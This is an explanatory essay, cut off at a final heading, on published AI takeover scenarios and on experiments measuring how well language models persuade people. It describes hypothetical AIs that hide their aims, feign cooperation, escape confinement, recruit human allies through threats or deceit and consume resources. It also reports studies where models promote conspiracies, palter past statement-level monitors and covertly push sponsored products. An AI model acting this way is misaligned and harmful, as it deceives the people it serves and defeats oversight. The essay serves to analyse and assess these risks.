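# Would a Superintelligent AI Manipulate People or Use Their Bodies as Raw Material? Persuasion and Resource Acquisition in Catastrophe Scenarios

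## The claim and the published scenarios behind it

Some researchers argue that an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people could destroy humanity without bearing it any ill will. The best-known statement of this idea is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), a chapter in an Oxford volume on global catastrophes. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote that the AI would neither hate nor love its victims, but that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else."

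The sentence describes harm from indifference. The AI has a goal that does not involve people, it needs material, and people are among the material within reach. Yudkowsky later restated the idea in economic terms, in a list of claims that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) printed and answered one by one. For a machine that makes paperclips, the opportunity cost of leaving you alive is the paperclips it could have made from you. Caplan agreed at least that AIs are not "automatically nice". The sentence is literally about bodies, but people who repeat it often mean more. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, quotes it in *But why would the AI kill us?* and then points to the energy stored in the whole biosphere, which animals already eat for fuel.

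The words "can use" rest on a large assumption. By the time the sentence appears in the 2008 chapter, the AI already has machines that can rearrange all the matter in the solar system. Yudkowsky reasons that, given such machines, people die unless the AI chooses its arrangement with some regard for living things. That reasoning is hard to fault. The disagreement starts over whether an AI could get those machines, or anything nearly as powerful.

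### Terms, and the thesis underneath

A *superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. A *misaligned* AI pursues aims its developers did not intend. Such aims can arise because developers train systems partly by rewarding answers and actions that human judges rate highly. Judges sometimes prefer a pleasing wrong answer to a true one, and training then strengthens whatever produced the wrong answer. The finished system may aim for good ratings instead of the good work its developers wanted. An *AI takeover* occurs when misaligned AI gains effectively all power against the will of humans.

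The remaining term, *instrumental convergence*, needs a fuller explanation because the atoms sentence depends on it. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, stated the thesis carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He begins with a companion claim, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on one beach. Bostrom argues that we can still predict some of what such a machine would do, because certain intermediate aims improve the chances of achieving nearly every final goal. A good planner will probably adopt them whatever it ultimately wants. He names five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming smarter, improving one's technology, and acquiring resources.

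Resource acquisition is the goal that could lead an AI to use people's bodies as raw material. Bostrom thinks that even an AI with no one to impress would want more than a modest stock of computers. With mature technology, it could turn matter and energy into almost anything it wanted, including more computing, backup systems and defences. Getting more resources would also become easier, because a single space probe that builds copies of itself could gather the resources of a large part of the observable universe after one launch.

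A small goal would not obviously limit an AI's use of resources either. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only purpose is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the AI carries on if it loses nothing by using resources and no other action has a higher expected value. The paper's conclusion mentions people in a footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

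Bostrom's claim is more qualified than the slogan. His thesis covers many intelligent agents in a wide range of situations, but not all. An agent that can't easily gather resources may not find it worth the effort. Rivals of similar power complicate matters in ways that he admits nobody fully understands. His case for unlimited acquisition concerns what he calls a singleton, an agent that faces no significant opposition.

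Because of the singleton condition, the strongest argument for consuming everything applies only after a takeover has succeeded, so it does not support the claim that a takeover would succeed. For an AI that still has to reckon with humans, the paper makes a weaker but perhaps more troubling argument. A machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi might cooperate with people for as long as that yields the most digits and stop once it expects to gain more by destroying them, so observers could infer little from its earlier good behaviour.

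### Could it, and would it?

Discussions of AI catastrophe easily confuse whether a superintelligence *could* take control and use up the resources people live on with whether it *would*. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, because a mind powerful enough to bake enormous cheesecakes need not want to.

Bostrom's 2012 paper is almost entirely about what an AI would do. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, addresses what AI could do in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes. He asks the reader to assume that AI systems, for some odd reason, have set out together to overthrow humanity, and considers only whether they would win. He thinks that if they would, people should worry even before considering the systems' motives, because hardly anything else could end civilization if it tried. People already worry in this way about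 nuclear arsenals whose owners have no present wish to fire them.

Still, the two questions need different evidence. An experiment in which a chatbot changes voters' minds helps show what an AI could do, but not what it would choose to do. A model that games its grading in training is evidence about aims, but doesn't help determine whether anyone can build a self-copying factory. The claim that the AI will use people as raw material requires a yes to both questions, so a firm no to either is enough to defeat it.

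### Four published scenarios

Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario is the most famous and the most specific. He argues that nothing in physics prevents a mind from running a million times faster than a human brain, and that such a mind would experience one week as more than 19,000 years. Human hands would be very slow by comparison, so it would look for the quickest way to get fast tools of its own. In his example, the AI learns to design proteins, orders DNA from laboratories that make it to specification, and finds one person whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into combining what arrives. The product is a crude molecular machine, which helps to build a better one, and so on. Yudkowsky guessed that the whole sequence would take about a week. He acknowledged that he had simply thought it up, and argued that a far better thinker would have found something better.

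In *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, MIRI retold this story and asked the public for others in which an AI goes from an internet-connected computer to substantial physical resources, preferably with technology that ordinary scientists would expect within fifteen years. Readers proposed an AI that breaks into one computer after another, an AI that grows rich through an honest business, and an AI whose advice is so good that everyone who ignores it falls behind. One reader questioned the assumption that the AI would hurry, since a machine that does not age could wait fifty years. One sceptic called the whole exercise a request for scary stories. Another imagined the same story written in 1920, with an AI that conquers the world by doing arithmetic over the telephone. The joke raises the serious objection that when a story gives the AI a technology that would make anybody powerful,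 the AI's power comes from that technology, and other people may well have it too by the time it exists.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes an AI that becomes good enough at designing AI to improve itself, and its abilities climb quickly. It then prepares in secret, hiding its aims, appearing cooperative and working to escape whatever confines it. When secrecy is no longer useful, it attacks openly in a way that gives people no chance to respond. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky summarises the abilities this requires, which Bostrom calls cognitive superpowers, as AI research, hacking, manipulating people, making money, planning, and developing weapons. Bostrom also allows that people might never be a target. An AI sure of its position could simply build over their habitat, which is the same idea as the atoms sentence, except that the AI uses the places people live rather than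 their bodies.

Karnofsky thinks the superpowers are unnecessary. His own scenario assumes AIs about as able as skilled humans who work remotely, and the danger comes from their number. Training a system takes far more computing power than running it. He supposes that the first human-level AI arrives around 2036 and, using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, calculates that whoever trained it could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies earn money, rent more hardware, and may eventually number in the billions.

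Karnofsky expects that humans could try to switch off the servers, and that the AIs would prepare by establishing what he calls headquarters, meaning property where they can run safely. Human allies would officially own the property. The AIs would recruit them through threats, deception or sincere promises of good treatment later. Until they have these sites, the AIs would mostly behave well. He compares them to a population that avoids hopeless local revolts and waits until it can rise together.

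The figure of several hundred million copies is uncertain. It is the computing power used for training divided by the amount needed to run one copy for a year. If human-level work requires ten times as much computing per copy, there would be a tenth as many copies. That would weaken Karnofsky's argument only a little. It would be weakened more if the copies did not coordinate, and he assumes from the start that they do.

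The most recent of the four is the extinction story in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A fictional company trains an AI called Sable. Copies of it get out of the company's control, acquire money and work through human helpers. An engineered disease then weakens humanity, and the survivors hand more and more of the economy to machines. In the final chapter, a full superintelligence pushes technology towards its physical limits, boils the oceans by using them as coolant and takes stars apart for fuel. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares call all of these technologies speculative in a sense and describe them as their best guess at what physics permits.

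They also class the ending's tiny molecular machines as molecular nanotechnology, the same broad category as in the 2008 story, though they approach it from biology. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that algae are already solar-powered factories that copy themselves, some in under a day. Whether anyone could build a better factory than algae is a large question about self-replicating machines. The important difference from the 2008 plot is that Sable gets a long way with people, computers and robots before it needs molecular machines.

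### What the stories have in common

The four scenarios differ in speed, tools and how clever the AI has to be, but they share the same basic structure. The AI must get people to do things for it, or at least not stop it (influence). It must reach computers, money and premises outside its developers' control (access). It must make physical things without depending on human goodwill (production). Then it uses the world's matter and energy for its own ends (consumption).

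| Scenario | Influence | Access | Production | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | One person, paid, blackmailed or fooled | The internet and commercial DNA laboratories | Molecular machines that build better ones | All matter in the solar system |
| Bostrom's 2014 book | Pretended cooperation, persuasion of its keepers | Escape from confinement, covert gathering of means | New weapons and self-copying technology | Human habitat, as a side effect of building |
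| Cold Takes | Allies won by threats, deceit or promises | Rented servers and property in human names | Factories, robots, military equipment | No part of the argument |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Human helpers, then a dependent public | Copies running outside the company | Robots, later molecular machines | Oceans as coolant, stars as fuel |

The Karnofsky row has a gap because his argument stops at defeat, by which he means that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Someone could accept that argument and still think the winning AIs would leave people alone. Every row includes influence, but the amount varies widely. Yudkowsky's AI needs one person willing to receive some vials and mix them, while Karnofsky's AIs need landlords, and perhaps political leaders or the heads of companies.

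### Long chains and many routes

In 2022, James Fodor objected that these many-part scenarios string together steps their authors never argue for. He was writing for readers who largely accepted such scenarios, and he singled out three of the steps.

The first is rapid science, which writers assume will follow from more and better thinkers. Fodor pointed out that the number of academic papers per year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years with no clear acceleration in progress. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that enthusiasts cite, mastered the board game Go in about a day by playing against itself. Go has fixed rules and players can see the whole board, whereas a scientist, Fodor wrote, cannot do research against itself.

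The second is building things. New machines need precision equipment, specific raw materials, repeated testing, and skills people learn only by doing the work. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to production at scale. He argued that strangers hired online will not build a nanofactory in a few months, however intelligent the AI directing them.

The third is command over people. Napoleon and Genghis Khan inspired loyalty through their presence and their record of victories, and Fodor doubted that a voice on a screen could do the same. An AI that worked through a human front man would depend on him, and if it relied on money, a government could freeze its accounts. Fodor objected that authors define their AI as able to solve these problems and then tell a story in which it does, though he did not call the problems insurmountable.

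The complaint about building is the strongest of the three, because experiments and construction take time that thinking does not remove. His examples support it a little less than he wants, since fighter jets are slow to build because of budgets and politics as well as physics. On science, a reader replied that prices in many industries fall predictably as investment accumulates, which suggests that effort produces progress, and pointed to AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The same reader noted that if discovery depends on ideas slowly building on one another, a society of AIs that think and communicate faster would speed up that process.

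Behind Fodor's complaint stands a rule of probability, and the people he criticises know it well. Yudkowsky warned in the 2008 chapter itself that each detail added to a story makes the whole less likely, while readers often find the detailed version more convincing. Suppose a takeover needs five steps in a row, and give each one a generous 0.8 chance of success, assuming the ones before it have succeeded:

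0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

Five steps that each look likely make a whole that probably fails. At 0.5 a step, the result is 0.03.

Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Part II*, also on the site of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that their own scenario is not a prediction. They grant that any particular path becomes very unlikely after a handful of plausible choices. A story has to follow one path, but they argue that many paths lead to the same outcome. An AI that cannot persuade a landlord may bribe one, or may break into a data centre and not need a landlord.

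The reply has arithmetic of its own. Keep the five steps, but give the AI three separate ways to accomplish each, and make every one of them no better than a coin toss. A step now fails only if all three ways fail, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. So each step succeeds with probability 0.875, and the whole chain comes to

0.875 × 0.875 × 0.875 × 0.875 × 0.875 = 0.51

Each route is much less likely to succeed than in the first calculation, 0.5 against 0.8, but the overall probability is higher. All these numbers are invented. They illustrate only that we can conclude very little from a long list of necessary steps without counting the alternatives at each step.

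Yudkowsky makes the same point with a chess analogy. You cannot predict a much stronger player's next move, but you can predict that they will win. The analogy is good up to a point, but chess has a long record of stronger players beating weaker ones, and both sides start with the same pieces. A superintelligence on a rented server would start with very few resources, and there is no record of such contests. Perhaps a superintelligence would always have a way to win, but that is disputed, and the analogy depends on it.

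The figure of 0.51 also depends on the routes being "separate", meaning that if one fails, the others remain just as likely to succeed. This is rarely true of real obstacles. For example, the suggestions MIRI collected include breaking into computers, running an honest business and giving irresistible advice. All three routes to power require a working connection to the outside world and operators who do not shut the AI down, so cutting the connection would block them all.

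The chance of success falls if one obstacle can block all three routes. Suppose such an obstacle has a 0.25 chance of arising at each step, and each route, taken alone, still works half the time overall. When the obstacle is absent, each route then succeeds with probability two thirds, and at least one succeeds with probability 0.96. The obstacle is absent with probability 0.75, so the step succeeds with probability 0.72, and five such steps all succeed with probability 0.20. If the three routes always succeed or fail together, having three is no better than having one, and the probability of completing all five steps drops back to 0.03.

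A failed attempt can also spoil the AI's other options. If people catch an AI trying to bribe a technician, they will probably look harder at its network traffic. This is why the AI in Bostrom's scenario stays quiet for so long and Karnofsky's AIs are patient. Counting the routes as though the AI could try each in turn undetected overstates how many it has.

Correlation between steps works in the AI's favour, however, and critics who multiply long chains tend to forget it. The more that success at every step depends on one underlying ability, the less the length of the chain matters. In the single chain, for example, the 0.8 chance of success at each step might be an average over two equally likely possibilities, a very capable AI that manages each step with probability 0.95 and a less capable one that manages each with 0.65. The first completes all five steps 77 percent of the time and the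 second 12 percent, so the overall chance is 0.44, compared with 0.33 from plain multiplication.

Much of the disagreement between Fodor and the people he criticises is about whether intelligence is a single quantity that helps about equally with persuasion, chemistry and manufacturing. If it is, an AI that succeeds at the first step will probably succeed at the rest. But if each is hard in its own way, because voters are stubborn, experiments are slow and factories need suppliers, the chances of success at each step must be multiplied together, and the overall chance quickly shrinks.

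## How well AI persuades people in controlled experiments

Persuasion is the part of these scenarios that researchers can test most directly. They can have a chatbot argue with thousands of people and measure how much their views change. The largest experiments date from 2025 and 2026. They overturned a finding that had looked fairly secure a year earlier, that chatbots and people are about equally persuasive.

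*Persuasion* here means changing what someone believes or does through communication. *Manipulation* is persuasion that works by deceiving people, pressuring them or exploiting their weaknesses, rather than by giving them reasons they can examine. Most experiments count any change of mind, whatever caused it, so a large effect is not by itself evidence of manipulation.

### How a persuasion experiment works

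In most of the studies, a participant reads a statement, such as a proposed government policy, and rates their agreement with it from 0 to 100. The participant then has a text conversation, often around ten minutes long, with a partner who argues for the statement, and rates their agreement again. Researchers randomly assign people to this conversation or to a control group, whose members chat about something unrelated or have no conversation.

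The effect is the difference between two averages:

effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

Suppose both groups start at 45 on the 0 to 100 scale, and the persuaded group ends at 58 while the control group ends at 46. Ratings rose by 13 in the persuaded group and by 1 in the control group, so the effect of persuasion is 12 percentage points (pp), where one point is one unit on the scale.

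An average effect of 12 percentage points could come from everyone moving 12 points, or from one person in five moving 60 points while the rest did not move, so it does not mean that 12 percent of people changed sides. The second pattern would be far more useful to anyone who needed a few committed helpers.

### AI against trained humans

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that directly compared human persuaders with language models, the systems behind chatbots. The AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, a difference indistinguishable from zero. But results varied considerably between studies, and the search for studies ended in May 2025. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message with no conversation, and some of the messages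 came from GPT-3, a model released in 2020.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then ran a much harder test, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. It comprised four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, supported the work. The team preregistered all four experiments, publishing its plans before collecting data so that it could not search the results afterwards for a flattering comparison.

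The first three experiments were about ten British policy questions. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI partners were leading commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, with instructions to persuade by providing information. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic.

The researchers sought skilled human opponents for the AI, as well as 132 ordinary online workers as a baseline. They held a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth back. They also hired 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. They chose the policy questions themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Finally, the researchers recruited 19 canvassers from a British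 fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect over the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

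The AI's effect was about 13 percentage points, roughly 50 percent larger than the debaters'. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the various groups of humans.

These averages could hide a few individuals who were more persuasive than the AI, so Hackenburg and colleagues looked for them. Across the first two experiments, they made 318 estimates of individual persuaders' ability, counting the coached debaters twice. The highest was 9.9 pp, 4 points below the AI's score in those experiments. The method pulls extreme scores towards the average, which would make an exceptional persuader look more ordinary, but an analysis without that adjustment found no more people who appeared to beat the AI than would be expected by chance.

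Coaching helped the human debaters little. The 43 who returned for the second experiment spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and check what the AI would have said at any point. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 pp, which could be chance. They had trailed the AI by 6.0 pp in the first experiment and trailed it by 4.1 pp in the second.

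The conditions favoured the AI in one respect, because the humans had to type their messages. Participants were strangers and could not paste in prepared material, and the humans could not start typing until their partner had replied. A debater's message averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, including reading and thinking, or about 34 words a minute. People speak several times faster. A spoken contest might therefore be closer, but a voice-based AI would also gain from speech, and this experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

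### Why the AI won

An earlier, larger study had already suggested that the sheer quantity of information was important. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. The researchers varied the models and their instructions to compare how much each change affected persuasion.

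| Change to the AI | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 pp |
| A later release of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different final training | 3.50 pp |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | 2.32 pp |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 pp |
| Information about the person it is talking to | 0.43 pp |

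Tailoring arguments to someone's personal details added less than half a point in the 2025 *Science* study, as the last row shows. This may be the most surprising result, because a common fear is that an AI will use such details to find the argument that works on one person alone. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. However, the models in the *Science* study had only a person's opinions and a handful of facts such as age and party, much less than a long private correspondence would reveal. Argyle's team saw no clear benefit from conversation, but in the *Science* study, which was larger, a conversation moved people 41 to 52 percent further than a 200-word message did.

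Other techniques from the psychology of persuasion also did worse than plain information. Two of them, recasting the issue in terms of the listener's moral values and drawing people out about their own experiences, did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive. Each additional checkable factual claim in a conversation was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 0.30 percentage points, and the number of such claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasion between the study's conditions.

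That is a correlation, and a persuasive model might happen to use many facts without the facts being what persuades people. The 2026 experiments came closer to a direct test. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and began replying in under a second, but in one condition the researchers made it wait about 92 seconds and held its messages to roughly the length of a debater's. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 pp, give or take about 1.7.

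When the AI was slowed, people's ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell about half as far, and people found the AI more human. So the AI lost its advantage mainly as a source of information, and seeming more human did not make up for that. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI is more persuasive because it makes more claims in the conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasive effect. The relationship is logarithmic, so going from 10 claims to 20 adds about as much persuasive effect as going from 20 to 40.

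The number of claims does not seem to fully explain these results, though. Coaching raised the debaters' output by 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies that they went from about three claims to between four and five. The slowed AI still made about 12. If only the number of claims mattered, it should have kept a clear lead over the debaters, but it had none. Each of the debaters' claims seems to have been more persuasive. Humans also did 1.4 pp better at equal claim counts in a statistical comparison that included the slowed AI, though that difference could be chance.

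The experiment shows that the AI's advantage depended on speed and length. The researchers removed both at once, along with many of the AI's claims, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The researchers also don't know why making more claims should work. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

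### True claims and false ones

An AI that persuades by giving more facts may become less accurate. In the 2025 *Science* study, fact-checking software, tested against professional fact-checkers, rated 81 percent of the AI's claims as accurate. But telling one version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence reduced its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent. David Rand, a senior author of the study, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model that has to supply many facts will "run out of good ones". The false claims seem to have been filler, since telling another model to make information up did not make it more persuasive.

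False claims don't seem to have made the AI less persuasive either. In the 2026 experiments, they were associated with about as much change of opinion as true ones. The proportion of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). The experiments didn't assign true and false claims at random, so this evidence is only correlational.

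*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An automated check rated about 91 percent of these theories false. A model was then randomly assigned to argue for or against each participant's theory. The study had no separate control group because earlier work had found almost no change in people who talked to an AI about something else.

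In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for it. The difference between these effects was not statistically significant. The ordinary GPT-4o performed about as well in both directions. Participants also thought the model promoting the conspiracy theory made stronger arguments and gave them more new information.

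Arguing for the truth was more likely to produce large changes in belief. In the same experiment, 16 percent of those who heard the case against their conspiracy theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. Participants were also more careful in public than in private. When they drafted social media posts, arguments against a conspiracy theory strongly influenced what they were willing to share, while arguments for it had little influence.

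Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the gain in conspiracy belief to 4.6 points, while arguments against conspiracies stayed about as effective as before. Part of the reduction came from the model arguing against the conspiracy instead. The model achieved the remaining 4.6-point gain mostly with true statements, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, a technique known as paltering. A monitor that checks an AI's statements one by one would miss much of this.

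How far a model will go along with such a request depends on its developer. Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised conspiracy belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the conspiracy, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Developers can evidently train a model not to mislead people on request. Such training is useful against human propagandists, but an AI takeover involves a misaligned model, which may lack this safeguard.

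### Votes, purchases, donations and trust

People can change their answer on a rating scale without consequence, and many policy questions are new to them, but they tend to have thought more about presidential candidates. Rand and another group of colleagues tested chatbots on voters before the 2024 US election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release for the resulting *Nature* paper, reports that 2,306 Americans rated Donald Trump and Kamala Harris and then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of them. The participants knew that it would try to persuade them.

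US voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved towards that candidate by up to about four points out of 100. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, report that Trump voters moved most, shifting 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. But Science News reports that Harris voters moved most, shifting almost four points towards Trump, while Trump voters moved only 2.3 points towards Harris. The shift was about 10 points in both Canada, with 1,530 participants, and Poland, with 2,118.

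The contrast fits the idea that information persuades, since Americans had already heard a lot about Trump and had less to learn from a six-minute chat. It also shows how much the size of an effect depends on the topic. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports Rand's estimate that about one in 25 people changed their vote in the United States and one in 10 in the other two countries.

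The scenarios require people to act, and the evidence on whether AI can persuade them to do so is newer. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Eighteen professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group. Claude Opus 4.6, which explained in concrete terms what a donation achieves, increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence is large in relative terms, and the money was real, but participants had only just received it.

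*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) came closer to testing manipulation. In the study, 2,012 regular readers chose an e-book to receive from a catalogue in which a randomly selected fifth of the titles were "sponsored." When an ordinary search page ranked those titles near the top, 22.4 percent of people chose one, compared with 61.2 percent when a chatbot actively promoted them. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered the chatbot's rate to 55.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. When the chatbot had instructions to hide the promotion, the rate was 40.7 percent, and fewer than 15 percent of people reported noticing any bias.

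Most participants in that experiment seemed to care little which book they got. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, more than 60 percent took the dollar, whether or not a chatbot had persuaded them. Steering people between options they see as nearly the same is easier than getting them to do something risky or wrong.

Trust built over days might be a better route to that, and one small study has tried to measure it. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) simulated the friendly early phase of a romance-investment scam, in which criminals befriend people online before talking them into fraudulent investments. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged daily messages with two partners, one human and one AI, believing both were human. Each partner then asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Volunteers agreed to 46 percent of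 the AI's requests and 18 percent of the human's, and they also reported trusting the AI more. A few briefly suspected it, but nearly all of them accepted its reassurances.

In a group of 22, those percentages amount to about ten people against four. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training who chatted as part of their normal work, whereas real scammers have months of practice. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game in the human's case and a productivity tool in the AI's, which may explain some of the gap. The study is decent evidence that a chatbot can pass as a friend for a week, but it is weak evidence that a chatbot does this better than a skilled criminal and provides little evidence about whether people would hand over their savings.

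### How quickly the effects fade

Much of the persuasive effect wears off. In the 2025 *Science* study, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. About a third of the effect remained among the American voters, News Central TV reported.

The longest follow-up comes from the contest with the debaters and canvassers. In September 2026, the researchers went back to participants in the three policy experiments, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 responded. Among these respondents, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp immediately after the conversation to 1.9 pp, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI still led by 1.5 pp. In the donation experiment, participants received another pound about four and a half months later, and neither the AI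 nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but the decline is so steep that the choice of analysis is unlikely to explain it.

Contrary information can undo the effect much faster. After the conspiracy experiments, participants who had heard the case for a theory talked to a second chatbot that corrected the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, their belief then fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before they talked to either chatbot. An AI that relied on persuasion would therefore have some reason to keep its helpers away from anyone who might argue with them.

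How much the fading matters depends on what the AI wants from people. In Yudkowsky's story, somebody has to mix the contents of a few vials, so a change of mind that lasts a day would be enough. Karnofsky's AIs need owners for their property and allies who stay loyal for months or years. On these figures, one good conversation would fall far short of securing that loyalty, so the AIs would have to keep talking to their allies or give them another reason to stay, such as money. Repeated conversations might maintain the effect or build on it, but none of these experiments tested that.

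## Whether persuasion in experiments carries over to the world

An AI that is better than champion debaters at changing minds should have some visible effect on elections, sales and public opinion. Experiments provide plenty of evidence of AI persuasion, but there is little evidence from outside them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) helped produce much of the experimental evidence, including Hackenburg and colleagues' June 2026 contests. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reviews two years of this work, covering dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants. One of the newer studies, with 14,779 participants, measured what people did as well as what they thought. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* that a conversation of about ten minutes raised the share of British adults who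 signed a real petition from about 21 to about 40 percent. But the approaches that changed opinions most were not always the ones that changed actions most, so opinion ratings are an uncertain guide to behaviour.

AISI acknowledges the limits of these studies. Most participants were paid adults who had agreed to take part, so the results don't show how often AI influences people in daily life, or whether a chatbot could hold the attention of someone who wasn't paid to listen.

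### Little sign of it in elections

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the experimental results do not carry over to the world. He says every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to persuasive AI and a reason to use it, so its effects should be visible by now. He looked for them first in the American midterm elections of November 2026.

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90 percent of that and lost badly. If the advertisements had changed minds late in the race, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

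This is weak evidence about persuasion by conversation, because viewers cannot argue with an AI-generated advertisement. Republicans might also have lost by more without the advertisements. Polling errors have many causes, and an error of four points could easily hide an effect of one or two.

Tadepalli's evidence on chatbots that canvass by text message is more relevant. One campaign reported that only 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied at all, and that 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. The average effect on everyone a campaign targets is

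effect per person targeted = share of people reached × effect on each person reached

In an experiment, nearly everyone targeted is reached. If the 1.7% of targeted voters who replied to the texts each moved by 13 points, roughly the AI's effect on policy questions in the June 2026 experiments, the average shift across all targeted voters would be 0.017 × 13, or about 0.2 points.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) also finds the real-world evidence much less impressive than the lab evidence. He ranks persuaders in rough tiers: the median person, the median professional at their own job, the best humans alive, and anything beyond them. His best guess is that current systems fall between the first two tiers, and he gives his general impression of real-world effects more weight than the experiments.

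That rating differs from the experimental results partly because Linch defines persuasion broadly. He includes mass persuasion, building relationships, deception and even inventing ideologies, so a system could be superb at ten-minute text arguments and still rate poorly overall. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) gives separate ratings for experiments and the real world. It places AI between professionals and the best humans in experiments and leaves the real-world rating unchanged.

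### Eight weeks with a chatbot that had an agenda

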